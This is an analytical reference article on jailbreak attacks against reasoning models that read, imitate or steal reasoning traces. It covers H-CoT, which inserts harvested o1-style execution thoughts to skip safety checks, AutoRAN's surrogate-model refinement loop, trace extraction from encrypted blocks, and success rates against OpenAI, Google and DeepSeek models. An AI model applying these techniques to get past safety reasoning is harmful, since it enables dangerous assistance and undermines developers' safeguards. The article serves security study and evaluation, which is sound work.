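# Attacks on language models that depend on access to the model's reasoning traces

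## What an attacker can see and change in a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell such models because the extra text improves results on mathematics, programming and long tasks that involve tools. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published attacks that read, copy or forge the trace, or recover it after a provider has hidden it. How worrying such an attack is depends on what the attacker must see or control, which the usual labels for attacker access don't specify.

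A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the preceding text. The server first joins the developer's instructions, the user's message and any tool output into a single sequence, with special markers between the parts. A reasoning model continues that sequence with its trace, a closing marker and then the answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide to reasoning in its Claude models, the model typically uses the trace to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon approaches that fail. OpenAI says a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. When the model uses tools, it may also reason between calls.

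Write x for the prompt, r for the trace and y for the answer. The model then samples from

P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

so that every token of the answer depends on the trace as well as on the prompt. Someone who can change only x has to find a prompt after which the model generates a convenient r by itself. Someone who can set r directly skips that first factor, and the model goes on to compute its answer from reasoning it never did.

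This matters for safety because some developers now have the model decide in its trace whether to refuse. *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-Based Safety Guardrails* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, OpenAI's deliberative alignment, in which the model first reasons about whether a request breaks the safety rules and answers only if it finds no breach. Anything that changes that reasoning can change whether the model refuses. Text that gets into a trace can also influence several later answers, because the GPT-5.6 models and Anthropic's newer models keep earlier reasoning in context. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 dropped it by default when a new turn began.

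### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

The standard terms for what an attacker knows come from security research on machine learning. AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025), defines three. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, and may send queries without knowing how the developer trained the model. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces that any normal user has. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

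Researchers who attack language models define white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks in different ways. Chen and colleagues call an attack white-box if it needs gradients, grey-box if it needs the markers of the chat format but no weights, and black-box if it needs neither. An attacker who downloads an open model and computes gradients on it, but has never seen its training data, is white-box by their definition and grey-box by NIST's. From here on, white-box means access to weights or gradients, grey-box means access to some internal details such as the chat format, and black-box means access to inputs and outputs only.

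The main problem with these definitions, which clearer boundaries would not fix, is that "outputs" can now mean several things. NIST wrote the definitions for predictive AI systems such as classifiers. A classifier returns a label, perhaps with a confidence score, so "query access" describes what the attacker sees fairly completely. A reasoning model may return an answer alone, or an answer with a count of reasoning tokens, a summary of the trace, an encrypted copy of the trace, or the trace itself, and the term "black-box" covers all of these cases.

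The AWS documentation page *Differences in thinking across model versions* (January 2026) compares two generations of Claude behind the same interface. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. An attacker with only an API key has black-box access to both. However, with 3.7 Sonnet, the attacker can read the full steps that led to a refusal, rather than a summary, and adjust the next prompt accordingly. An attack that works on 3.7 Sonnet may depend entirely on this difference, but readers could not tell that from the term "black-box" in a paper's abstract.

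Sorting attacks by technique also doesn't show which ones require access to the model's reasoning. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developers trained it to refuse. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey since revised to cover work through 2026, divides jailbreaks into six families by how the attacker generates the prompt. The name of one family, "reasoning-exploiting" attacks, shows that the attacks use the model's reasoning against it, but not whether the attacker has to see that reasoning.

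### What the attacker reads, what the attacker writes, and when

Three questions do better. What does the attacker read? What does the attacker write? And when does the attacker need that access?

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a model will process, in order to override what the model's user or developer asked for. An attacker who hides these instructions in a web page for other people's AI agents to come across may never see any of the agents' responses.

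An attacker can learn a little more from token counts, which providers report because they bill for reasoning. In a sample response in the June 2026 version of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the customer pays for but does not see. An attacker can compare counts to tell whether one prompt caused more reasoning than another. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) also used the reported counts to check whether the traces they had recovered were about the right length.

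An attacker can read a reasoning summary, but at Anthropic a different model writes it, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas, so it may be enough for an attacker who wants to know which consideration led to a refusal. It is probably less useful to one who wants to imitate the wording of the target's own reasoning, because the summary replaces that wording.

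An attacker who holds an encrypted reasoning block has the whole trace and can send it to the server, but cannot read it. Panfilov and colleagues give three functions for these blocks. Encryption hides the reasoning from competitors, an authentication code lets the provider detect tampering, and keeping the block on the client spares the provider from storing the state of every conversation. The client sends the block back with the next request, and the server decrypts it.

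At the top of the scale is the raw trace, exactly as the model generated it.

Write access varies just as much. Anyone with an account can write user text. An attacker with no connection to the victim's account may still be able to write third-party content, such as a document, a web page or the output of a tool. Prefill goes further by letting the client write the beginning of the model's own turn, which the model continues as if it had generated those words itself. The strongest permission is to write the trace. An attacker can type any trace on a machine they control, but on a closed API the client can only return blocks that the provider's server made. For example, when Anthropic's server has sent a block with the readable text left out, it ignores any text that the client adds and reconstructs the reasoning from the encrypted copy. The client still chooses which blocks to send and where,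 and Panfilov and colleagues used that choice to get weaker models to transcribe blocks that stronger models from the same provider had produced.

An attacker with an ordinary account can send a message containing several paragraphs of imitation reasoning in the target model's style, but this text is still part of the user message, not the model's trace. Whether the model treats it as its own reasoning is an empirical question. Similarly, knowing what the chat format's markers look like counts as knowledge in NIST's sense, but it does not guarantee the write permission needed to have a server process them as markers rather than as ordinary characters.

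An attacker's access can differ completely between crafting time, when the attacker prepares the attack, and attack time, when the attacker sends it to the target. NIST's taxonomy also has a time dimension, but it divides training from deployment, and both crafting and sending usually happen after training. An attacker might spend a week computing gradients on a surrogate model, a fully observable stand-in for the target, and then paste the finished text into a chat window. Calling this attack "white-box" is fair for the crafting but misleading for the sending. Conversely, some attacks never require weights but depend on reading the target's trace after every attempt. These attacks stop working when the provider hides the trace, unless a summary or some other signal can take its place.

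Hiding a model's reasoning traces stops attackers from reading them during an attack, but attackers can still use traces collected before the provider hid them, or traces from other models that expose them.

### Static template, harvested-trace and live-trace attacks

Most published attacks fall into three types, based on the answers to the three questions. In a static template attack, the attacker writes the text in advance, and it doesn't depend on the target's reasoning in that exchange, though the attacker may insert a different request each time. In a harvested-trace attack, the attacker's prompt includes reasoning text collected earlier from the target or another model. In a live-trace attack, the attacker has to read or write the target's reasoning during the attack. "Harvested-trace" and "live-trace" are this reference's own labels.

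| Type of attack | Trace access at crafting time | Trace access at attack time | What the attacker writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static template | Not required | None | User text or third-party content |
| Harvested-trace | Reads traces from the target or another model | None | User text that contains the collected reasoning |
| Live-trace | Optional | Reads or writes the target's trace | User text if the attack only reads; prefill or the trace itself if it writes |

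The types can overlap. If an attacker collects one trace, builds a prompt around it and sends that prompt unchanged to every target, the attack is both harvested and static. It is then useful to report both that the attacker needed to see a trace to build the prompt and that reusing it requires no further access to traces.

Some attacks belong to none of the three types. In PAIR, one language model writes a jailbreak prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt, often succeeding in fewer than 20 queries. PAIR is not static, because the prompt changes between attempts, and it is not a live-trace attack, because it needs only the target's replies and not the reasoning behind them. An adaptive attack on a reasoning model can easily be mistaken for a live-trace attack when the API returns the trace and answer together, because the attacker reads both but may need only the answer.

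An attack can use a reasoning trace without needing it. Researchers who develop an attack while able to see the target's full reasoning have shown that this access is sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, someone has to rerun the attack without the trace.

In some attacks, the trace is the goal rather than the means. Asking whether such an attack needs the trace would be circular, so the relevant factor is the access the attacker had before succeeding. Panfilov and colleagues had an ordinary API account, encrypted blocks, and a model from the same provider that would accept the blocks.

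### What the providers return

Providers revise these interfaces every few months, so a statement about them is worth little without its date.

As of 22 November 2026, OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning traces of its hosted models. The API reports the number of reasoning tokens and includes a summary if the client requests one. Customers may have to verify their organisation to get summaries from the latest models. If the client has turned storage off or the customer has a zero-retention arrangement, OpenAI stores no copy of the response, and the response also includes an encrypted reasoning block. On 4 June 2026, clients still had to request this block, but by November it was included by default.

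The blocks have become easier to get but harder to reuse. OpenAI's server removes the reasoning from a request if the client has switched to another model family, moved down to a less capable model or changed organisation. OpenAI describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs or reasoning of another. From GPT-6.2 on, the server also removes reasoning if the client has inserted or edited anything earlier in the conversation, or if the identifier for the end user has changed. The response can include the reason for the removal, which helps developers, and presumably attackers, find mistakes. OpenAI's undated article *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety instead as the reason for showing only summaries of the older o3 and o4-mini models' reasoning.

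As of 25 November 2026, Anthropic's API has no setting that returns the raw trace. The client gets either a summary or an empty field, and the empty field is the default on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, and Claude 5 and later models. Both responses include an encrypted copy of the full reasoning in the signature field. Summaries from Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models reveal slightly more because their first few lines are more detailed. On several recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, a request to reproduce the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused, and the API has a separate category for these refusals.

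Anthropic restricts returned blocks much as OpenAI does. For seven of its models, all from the 5.1, 5.2 and 5.5 releases, the API checks whether anything before a returned block has changed and can reject the request if it has. Blocks from the four newest of these (Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2) work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. Among recent models, reasoning mostly carries over only from a lower-tier model to a higher-tier one. On Anthropic's own API, for example, Fable 5.2 can read Opus 5.5's reasoning, but switching from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 drops Fable 5.2's reasoning. Prefill is unavailable from Claude 4.6 onwards, and on earlier models it does not work while reasoning is switched on.

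As of 6 September 2026, Google's arrangement is similar to Anthropic's. Google withholds the raw reasoning traces of its Gemini models but returns a count of thinking tokens, encrypted representations of the reasoning called "thought signatures", and, on request, a summary. In Google's Interactions API, every reasoning step has a signature, but the summary is optional and may be empty, according to Google's undated page *Gemini thinking*. At the lowest thinking level, Google rejects requests that lack the signatures, according to an undated Google Cloud page. Google differs most clearly from Anthropic in write access. Every Gemini model that Panfilov and colleagues tested in July 2026 accepted a prefilled beginning of the visible answer.

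Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an attacker who runs one is not limited to what a provider returns. They can read the entire trace, write any text into it and compute gradients. Chen and colleagues attacked five such models, from OpenAI, Alibaba, Microsoft and DeepSeek, in October 2025. This access applies only to the attacker's own copy, and a company that builds a product on an open model can still hide the trace from its users. OpenAI advises this for its own open models in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (undated), because the raw trace may contain harmful content or disclose the developer's instructions. An attacker may therefore be unable to see gpt-oss's reasoning in someone else's product, but still have an identical copy of the model on which to develop the attack.

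Classifying an attack on DeepSeek's hosted API or xAI's Grok requires the company's documentation for the date of the attack. DeepSeek's API may not return all the reasoning that people can see when they run the downloadable weights themselves, and xAI may handle reasoning traces differently from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### What the attacker is after

Attackers exploit reasoning traces for at least four purposes: to get harmful answers, hijack agents, steal secrets and copy a model's capabilities. The attacker's purpose largely determines which kinds of access are realistic.

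An attacker who wants harmful answers is normally the customer, who writes the prompts and reads whatever the API returns, including any reasoning trace the provider displays. What counts as a successful attack is somewhat ambiguous. Panfilov and colleagues report cases in which the visible answer refused a malicious request while the hidden reasoning contained hazardous information. A study that scores only the answer would count those cases as failed attacks.

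In agent hijacking, by contrast, the agent works for someone else. The attacker can usually write only third-party content, and the victim receives the response, along with any summary or encrypted block. This makes it hard for the attacker to read the target's reasoning during the attack. Anyone who claims that a live-trace attack threatens other people's agents therefore needs to explain how the trace reaches the attacker.

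An attacker can collect encrypted reasoning from other people's past sessions. Developers publish logs of their work with coding agents, and those logs can include encrypted blocks of reasoning that the developers themselves cannot read. Panfilov and colleagues call someone who collects these blocks a third-party attacker, while a first-party attacker generates the reasoning with their own account. Third-party attackers usually want passwords, API keys and personal data that ended up in the reasoning, sometimes without having appeared in anything the user typed.

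A competitor may want to copy a model's capabilities by training another model on its reasoning. Peng and colleagues do not include this goal in their list of jailbreak objectives, which ranges from harmful content and evaded filters to leaked private information and control over the model's behaviour. NIST's scheme would probably class it as a privacy compromise, along with stealing secrets, because NIST uses that term for leaks of proprietary information about a model as well as leaks of data. A single reasoning block from a careless upload can expose a password, but a competitor needs traces in bulk, across many kinds of task, at a price per trace that makes the exercise worthwhile. An interface that drops a block whenever it is sent to a weaker model therefore hinders a competitor much more than someone looking for secrets.

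## H-CoT: reusing reasoning that the model displayed

*H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for "Hijacking Chain-of-Thought", introduced the first well-known jailbreak built on displayed reasoning. Researchers at Duke University and Accenture collected the thoughts that OpenAI's o1 displayed while answering harmless questions, imitated them for harmful requests, and put the imitations into ordinary messages. In January 2025, o1 refused nearly all of the harmful requests when they were sent alone, but answered nearly all of them when the imitated reasoning was included.

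H-CoT attacks a model using reasoning that the model previously displayed, but it is unclear whether other text would have worked as well.

### Justification and execution

Kuo and colleagues divide a model's reasoning into two phases. In the justification phase, the model considers whether its safety policy allows it to answer. In the execution phase, it works out how to do what the user asked. With x for the request, T_J for justification thoughts, T_E for execution thoughts and O(x) for the answer, they draw the process as a line:

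x → T_J1 → T_J2 … → T_E1 → T_E2 … → O(x)

The H-CoT paper calls this division a simplification, because real reasoning can move back and forth between justification and execution. If the model decides during justification to refuse, there is often no execution phase. The researchers illustrate both phases with thoughts that o1 displayed, and had no way to check the division inside the model.

The H-CoT researchers first targeted o1's justification. They took thoughts in which o1 had expressed caution or an intention to refuse, rewrote them to state that the request complied with policy, and added the altered text to the request. They report that o1 consistently refused, but give no success rate for this version. They say the attack also failed when the message included imitated execution thoughts.

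This failure makes sense because the altered text was only part of the prompt. After processing the prompt, o1 still generated its own trace, where it could check the request again.

The version that worked left out justification and combined the harmful request with imitated execution thoughts, written as if the model had already started on the task. Kuo and colleagues reasoned that o1 would then continue the task without first checking whether to comply.

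### What the attacker needed at each stage

To prepare the attack, the researchers handwrote a related question for each harmful request, mild enough for o1 to answer without considering its policy. They sent these questions to o1 and collected 5 to 10 sets of displayed thoughts, apparently for each request. This stage required only an account on a service that displayed reasoning.

The reasoning that o1 displayed was probably a summary, not its raw trace. Kuo and colleagues describe displayed thoughts of this kind as "summarized chain-of-thought outputs", and their examples from o1 consist of a short heading followed by a sentence or two. This weakens one of their reasons for the design. They argue that copying the model's native style avoids introducing anything unfamiliar that might trigger its defences, but the style they copied from o1 was that of its reasoning summaries. It also means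 the attack didn't depend on the exact wording of o1's raw trace. Providers that hide raw traces but return summaries therefore still supply the kind of material H-CoT used, though the 2025 results don't show how their current models would respond to it.

Next, a person or a language model wrote execution thoughts for the harmful request, using the collected thoughts as a pattern. This step did not require querying the target model. The resulting text imitated o1's reasoning, but o1 had never generated it for that request.

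Finally, the attacker sent the request and the imitation together as user text. The attack could succeed in a single exchange, without prefill or access to the model's weights or the chat format's markers. The attacker had to read the model's answer, but not the reasoning behind it.

The imitation has to fit the request, so an attacker has to prepare a new text for each new request. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit when they tested H-CoT in *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts*. They restricted their comparison to the 50 requests in the original study, the only ones for which texts existed. They didn't have to collect any reasoning, because Kuo and colleagues had already published those texts.

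Others have reused H-CoT material in the same way. *Self-ReSET* (2026), a study of how to train models to recover from unsafe reasoning, used a published set of H-CoT prompts collected from DeepSeek-R1 as a fixed test of two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek's. In *Reasoning as an Attack Surface*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran H-CoT against o1, broke the resulting traces into components, and used these as the starting material for an automated search for new attack prompts. The search required only the target's replies. Many later attackers can therefore use reasoning that one team collected, even if they have no access to displayed reasoning themselves.

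Descriptions of H-CoT's access requirements are hard to reconcile. Li and colleagues call it a static template. *SAGE-CoT*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 machine-learning conference, lists it among attacks that typically require "privileged access to internal CoT traces or manual prompt engineering". Li and colleagues' description fits the prompt as sent, when its text no longer changes, while *SAGE-CoT*'s fits the preparation of that prompt. "Privileged" is too strong, however, because any o1 user could read the displayed thoughts on the screen. "Static template" is also slightly misleading, because it suggests that the attacker can insert any request into the same text.

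### The tests on OpenAI's models

Kuo and colleagues built a benchmark, Malicious-Educator, with 50 requests in ten categories, including economic crime, terrorism, self-harm and cybercrime. In each request, the user claims to be teaching students or professionals and asks for a detailed criminal method. OpenAI's policy allowed its models to discuss harmful subjects in general terms for education, so the framing gave the model a reason to help, but the details requested went well beyond the policy.

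The researchers designed the requests so that o1 would refuse them, so the low success rate without an attack is partly a result of that design and does not estimate how often o1 answered harmful requests in general. The design makes the effect of the attack easier to see, because hardly any of the requests would have succeeded without the attack.

They tested o1 and o1-pro in January 2025 through ChatGPT's web interface, using five paid accounts in the United States, and o3-mini through an API. Each request got ten attempts on o1 and o3-mini, and five on the more expensive o1-pro. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of all attempts that succeeded. An attempt failed if the model refused or gave only crime prevention advice or emotional support.

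For comparison, the H-CoT paper also tested two older jailbreaks: DeepInception, which hides a request inside fiction, and SelfCipher, which sets up a fake encrypted conversation. It did not run either on DeepSeek-R1 or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. It tested those two models with five attempts per request and a different way of collecting the reasoning.

| Model | ASR without attack | DeepInception | SelfCipher | H-CoT | Source of the inserted reasoning |
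|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 32.0% | 94.6% | o1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 97.6% | o1 |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 28.6% | 75.4% | 98.0% | o1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | – | – | 96.8% | Mostly the target itself |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.6% | – | – | 100.0% | Mostly the target itself |

On o1, successes rose from 4 to 473 out of 500 attempts. Each request appears ten times, so the attempts are not independent, but the increase is large enough to be clear without a precise statistical analysis.

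A language model also rated the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 5, with failures scored as 0. The average for o1 rose from 0.04 to 4.30. These ratings separate the attacks more clearly than the success rates do. On o3-mini, H-CoT averaged 4.51, while SelfCipher averaged only 1.42 despite succeeding in three quarters of attempts, so many of its successes must have been fairly mild.

These results are historical, because OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google have since replaced the five models. Results for the web version of o1 varied even in early 2025. Kuo and colleagues found that it resisted the requests less well in February than in January, and that connecting through proxies in other places also changed the results. They suspected that competition from DeepSeek-R1 had led OpenAI to give up some safety, but the only evidence they offer is the timing.

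Zhang and colleagues used the API instead, so that others could reproduce their results. They measured success rates for H-CoT of 70% on o1 and 80% on o3-mini, lower than the original figures but still high. They used a different version of o3-mini, because OpenAI had retired the one in the first study, and they also judged replies differently. There is no way to tell whether the interface, the model version or the judging method lowered the rates. H-CoT did worse on some later models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reported a newer attack with higher success rates than H-CoT on models from several companies.

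### Reasoning from o1, used against o3-mini

The o3-mini result matters most for the question of access because the attacker never saw the target's reasoning, either when preparing the attack or when sending it. Kuo and colleagues had access to o3-mini through OpenAI's early-access programme for safety testing, and its API did not return any thoughts. They reused the texts they had prepared from o1's thoughts and succeeded in 98.0% of attempts. Hiding o3-mini's reasoning gave no protection from this attack as long as o1 displayed its own.

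The paper's discussion of this result contradicts its table. In the discussion, Kuo and colleagues call the o3-mini results "relatively lower than o1", suggest that the borrowed reasoning may be the cause, and recommend tailoring it to each series of models. However, o3-mini has a higher success rate than o1 (98.0% against 94.6%) and a higher average harmfulness rating. Its success rate is higher in seven of the ten categories, equal in two and lower only in national security, by less than two percentage points. This comparison therefore doesn't support the recommendation.

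The comparison also does not show that borrowed reasoning works as well as the target's own, because the o3-mini version they tested was easier to jailbreak in general. SelfCipher, which uses no harvested reasoning, succeeded more than twice as often on it as on o1. Measuring how much less effective borrowed reasoning is would require attacking the same model once with its own reasoning and once with another model's. The researchers could not do this on o3-mini without access to its thoughts. They could have done it on o1-pro, whose thoughts users could see in the web interface, but they used the o1 texts there too.

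There is a little evidence that the attack transfers between companies' models. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini had each refused two of the requests in all five attempts, but answered them when Kuo and colleagues added reasoning text from o1. Two requests per model are too few for a useful estimate of how often this works, but they show that the target and the source of the reasoning can come from different developers.

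Research on ordinary problem solving makes this kind of transfer less surprising. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measured how often models reached the right answer when given the first part of another model's reasoning. With as little as 20% of the reasoning, models solved questions they had previously failed. Transfer worked better within a family of models, but the very small Qwen3-0.6B could also use reasoning from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, even though that reasoning looks quite different from its own. Models without a reasoning mode also did better when given the clean explanation that a stronger model wrote after its thinking. These experiments tested problem solving rather than refusals, so they explain why a model can continue another model's reasoning but not why it would stop checking whether it should do so.

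### DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking

The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini measure something different from the OpenAI figures. Both models answered most of the harmful requests without an attack, so the researchers didn't need mild substitute questions. When a request had succeeded at least once, they added the reasoning from the successful attempt to the same request.

An attacker who follows this procedure already has a harmful answer before the attack begins, so the attack mainly makes the model comply more reliably. Success rose from 79.2% to 96.8% on DeepSeek-R1 and from 91.6% to 100% on Gemini. On o1, however, the attack produced answers that the model almost never gave otherwise. For the two requests that each model had always refused, the researchers first used o1's reasoning to get an answer, then reused the reasoning that the target model displayed with that answer.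 This raised the success rate on those requests to 100%.

DeepSeek's service often displayed a harmful answer and then replaced it with an apology. Kuo and colleagues point out that a user can capture both the answer and the full reasoning before they disappear.

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini also differed from o1 in the justification phase. The researchers left the justification thoughts in the copied reasoning, and this did not make either model refuse. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the developers of these models gave safety a lower priority than OpenAI did. This may be right, since both models were already much more willing to answer. However, the inserted text also differed. The researchers gave o1 a justification they had rewritten to contradict its judgement, while the other two models got justifications they had generated themselves before answering. A fairer comparison would use rewritten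 justifications on all three models.

The details of the inserted reasoning affected Gemini's answers. When asked the same question five times, Gemini might list two to four criminal strategies. When the researchers inserted the reasoning from an answer that listed four, later answers listed at least four. When they inserted the reasoning from an answer that began with "certainly", five more answers began the same way. This could mean that Gemini treated the inserted reasoning as its own, but a model might also copy the length and tone of any example in its prompt.

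### Why the attack might work

Kuo and colleagues offer an explanation based on information theory. They suppose that, during execution, a model tries to minimise the entropy of its execution thoughts, meaning its uncertainty about how to solve the problem:

min over T_E of H(T_E | x)

During justification, they suppose, it tries to maximise the mutual information between its reasoning and the safety policy. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

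max over T_J of I([x, T_J]; policy)

On this account, an altered justification conflicts with the policy and lowers the mutual information, so that

I([x, T_J altered]; policy) < I(x; policy)

The model then generates a new justification to make up for the loss, and refuses. Imitated execution thoughts contain no single claim about policy that the model can check, so it would have to compare a whole line of reasoning with the policy. This is harder, and the model's tendency to finish the task prevails.

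They say that this is an analogy and not a formal proof. It can't be more than that, because the inequality fails under the standard definition of mutual information. They treat the policy as fixed, and nothing can reduce uncertainty about something fixed, so both sides equal zero. Even if the policy were uncertain, extra text could not lower the total:

I([x, T]; policy) = I(x; policy) + I(T; policy | x) ≥ I(x; policy)

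The last inequality holds because conditional mutual information is never negative. The rest of the argument is an informal hypothesis that an explicit claim about policy prompts the model to check it, while half-finished work does not. This is plausible and fits the results on o1, but the researchers did not measure any of the quantities in their equations.

They also cite a change of language as evidence that the attack disrupted o1's safety reasoning. During the attack, o1 sometimes displayed thoughts in Hebrew, Arabic, Japanese and other languages, although all the prompts were in English. The inserted text evidently disturbed the reasoning, but a change of language doesn't show that o1 skipped a safety check. A count of how often o1 displayed justification thoughts with and without the inserted text would have been more informative, but the researchers don't report one.

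Zhang and colleagues' results on three other OpenAI models are a bigger problem for the explanation. H-CoT succeeded on 88% of the requests with GPT-3.5, 92% with GPT-4o and 96% with GPT-4.1. These models don't generate a separate reasoning trace before they answer, so the attack can't have worked by making them skip the justification phase of a trace. The models weren't easy targets either, since all three refused all 50 requests without an attack, and SelfCipher succeeded on only 10% of them with GPT-4.1.

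H-CoT may work differently on reasoning models than on other models. A simpler possibility is that the inserted text works on both as ordinary prompt content, for example by presenting the task as legitimate and already under way. Zhang and colleagues note that H-CoT's reasoning has an educational setting, and that in separate tests with other harmful prompts, reasoning models sometimes offered to help if the purpose was educational. The models refused the benchmark requests even though these already included an educational purpose, so stating the purpose is not enough by itself, but adding several paragraphs of reasoning that take it for granted might be.

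### The missing control

To find out whether the harvested reasoning matters, the researchers needed a control that used reasoning text from an unrelated source. For example, someone who had never seen o1's thoughts could have written a plan of similar length for the same request. If that plan had worked equally well, an attacker would not need any displayed reasoning. If it had done much worse, that would be good evidence that the harvested reasoning contributed to the attack.

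DeepInception and SelfCipher scored lower than H-CoT, which shows that H-CoT was a stronger attack. But they differ from it in almost every respect, including their setting and whether they contain any detail about how to do the task, so the comparison doesn't show which part of H-CoT made the difference. The success on o3-mini shows that the reasoning need not come from the target model, but it doesn't identify that part either, because the text still came from a model whose reasoning the researchers could read.

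A control for style, using text that sounds like o1 but concerns an unrelated subject, would also have been useful. Later work on forged reasoning tests more directly whether style alone is enough. Without such controls, the H-CoT experiments show that displayed reasoning was sufficient to build a very effective attack on o1, but not whether it was necessary.

This uncertainty also affects the defence that Kuo and colleagues recommend. They advise developers to hide the justification phase and any mention of safety policy during execution, and they welcome an update in which OpenAI's web interface replaced o3-mini's thoughts with "None" for certain dangerous requests. However, their attack on o1 used execution thoughts collected from harmless questions. If developers hid thoughts only when a request looked dangerous, attackers could still collect thoughts from harmless questions and reuse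 texts they had already prepared. Kuo and colleagues recognise the problem of reuse, and say that developers also need to make models resist imitated reasoning.

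## AutoRAN: revising the prompt after reading each reply

H-CoT required people to collect displayed reasoning and write a new imitation of it for every harmful request. In *AutoRAN*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a second model to automate this work and added a loop that revises the prompt when the target refuses. The revised version of *AutoRAN* (2026), which appeared at a computational linguistics conference, adds tests of which parts of the attack matter. These show that the attack depends heavily on reasoning from the attacker's own model and only slightly on reasoning from the target.

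### How the loop works

The attacker needs a surrogate model that will reason about harmful requests. Liang and colleagues used a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that runs on a single graphics card. Another developer had removed most of this version's tendency to refuse.

For each request, the surrogate writes out its own reasoning about the task. It then puts the main steps into a fixed template that gives the request a respectable purpose, and the attacker sends the result as an ordinary user message. The researchers expected this to work because weak and strong reasoning models tend to break a task into similar steps, even if the strong model works out each step much better. The attacker hasn't seen any of the target's reasoning yet, so the first attempt is a harvested-trace attack that uses a trace from the attacker's own machine.

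If the target gives a substantive answer, the surrogate scores it from 1 to 10 for how well it fulfils the harmful request. The attack ends if the score is at least 7. Otherwise, the surrogate rewrites the prompt to make the request clearer. If the target refuses and the interface shows some reasoning, the surrogate revises the prompt to address the reason for the refusal. If the target refuses and shows no reasoning, the surrogate starts again. It also starts again after every fourth attempt, and stops after ten. The target does not see earlier attempts.

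Only one branch of this loop, the one for refusals with visible reasoning, is supposed to read the target's trace.

### What the loop reads

Liang and colleagues say the attacker has black-box access, but in their algorithm every query returns the target's "thinking process" as well as its answer. They don't specify whether this is the raw trace or a summary. For o4-mini it was almost certainly a summary, because OpenAI did not show users the raw traces of o3 or o4-mini. The paper's later examples from o4-mini also consist mostly of short headings followed by a sentence or two, like the sample summary in OpenAI's documentation.

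Gemini 2.5 Flash is harder to classify. The published example is a long run of notes that restates the request, lists what the user has supplied and ends with a plan, so it reads more like a raw trace. The researchers used Google's AI Studio website for this model in May 2025, and they may have seen more there than the summaries Google's API now returns.

An attacker with only API access would therefore see at most a summary of the reasoning from o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3. For the two open-weight models that AutoRAN attacked, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, what the attacker sees depends on the company that hosts them.

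The paper also doesn't clearly distinguish the reasoning trace from reasoning implied by a refusal. One case study describes a one-sentence refusal as containing "implied reasoning". The pseudocode passes both the refusal and the trace to the surrogate, but the published instructions for this step have a field only for the target's response, not its trace. The researchers may have put both in that field. If they didn't, the step that is supposed to exploit the target's reasoning used only its refusals.

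### Adaptive attacks and live-trace attacks

An adaptive attack can use any feedback to choose the next attempt, while a live-trace attack needs the model's reasoning. Suppose someone asks a model how to open a locked car without the key, and the model replies only that it can't help. The person has to guess why. If a summary of its reasoning shows that the model refused because nothing suggested the user owned the car, the person knows what to change. But if the model explains in its reply that it helps only owners, the trace adds no new information.

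Seeing the trace is therefore most useful when a model identifies a specific objection but refuses without explaining why. Even then, a summary may leave the objection out. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, o4-mini refused after displaying five short notes about preparing educational material, none of which gave a reason to refuse. The last note mentioned two considerations to respect. The surrogate added a sentence repeating both almost word for word, and the next attempt succeeded.

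In this case, the summary gave the surrogate some wording but didn't explain the refusal. A single example can't rule out that the surrogate would have written a similar sentence after seeing only the refusal, or that o4-mini would have complied on a second attempt anyway.

### Success rates

The researchers took 50 requests each from AdvBench and HarmBench and 54 from StrongREJECT, three standard collections of harmful requests. They tested o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in May 2025 and added the other models later. Their ASR is the share of requests that succeed at least once within ten attempts. The H-CoT study counted every attempt separately, so the two studies' figures are not comparable. On HarmBench, for example, AutoRAN succeeded against o4-mini on all 50 requests but needed about 85 queries, so 59% of its attempts succeeded.

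| Target | ASR, surrogate as judge | ASR, GPT model as judge | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100% | 94–100% | 1.00–1.06 |
| o4-mini | 100% | 96–100% | 1.35–1.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 88–98% | 1.02–1.11 |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 86–94% | 1.05–1.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | – | – |

The ranges cover the three benchmarks. A second random sample of requests gave similar results on o4-mini. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* later used AutoRAN as a baseline for its own attack.

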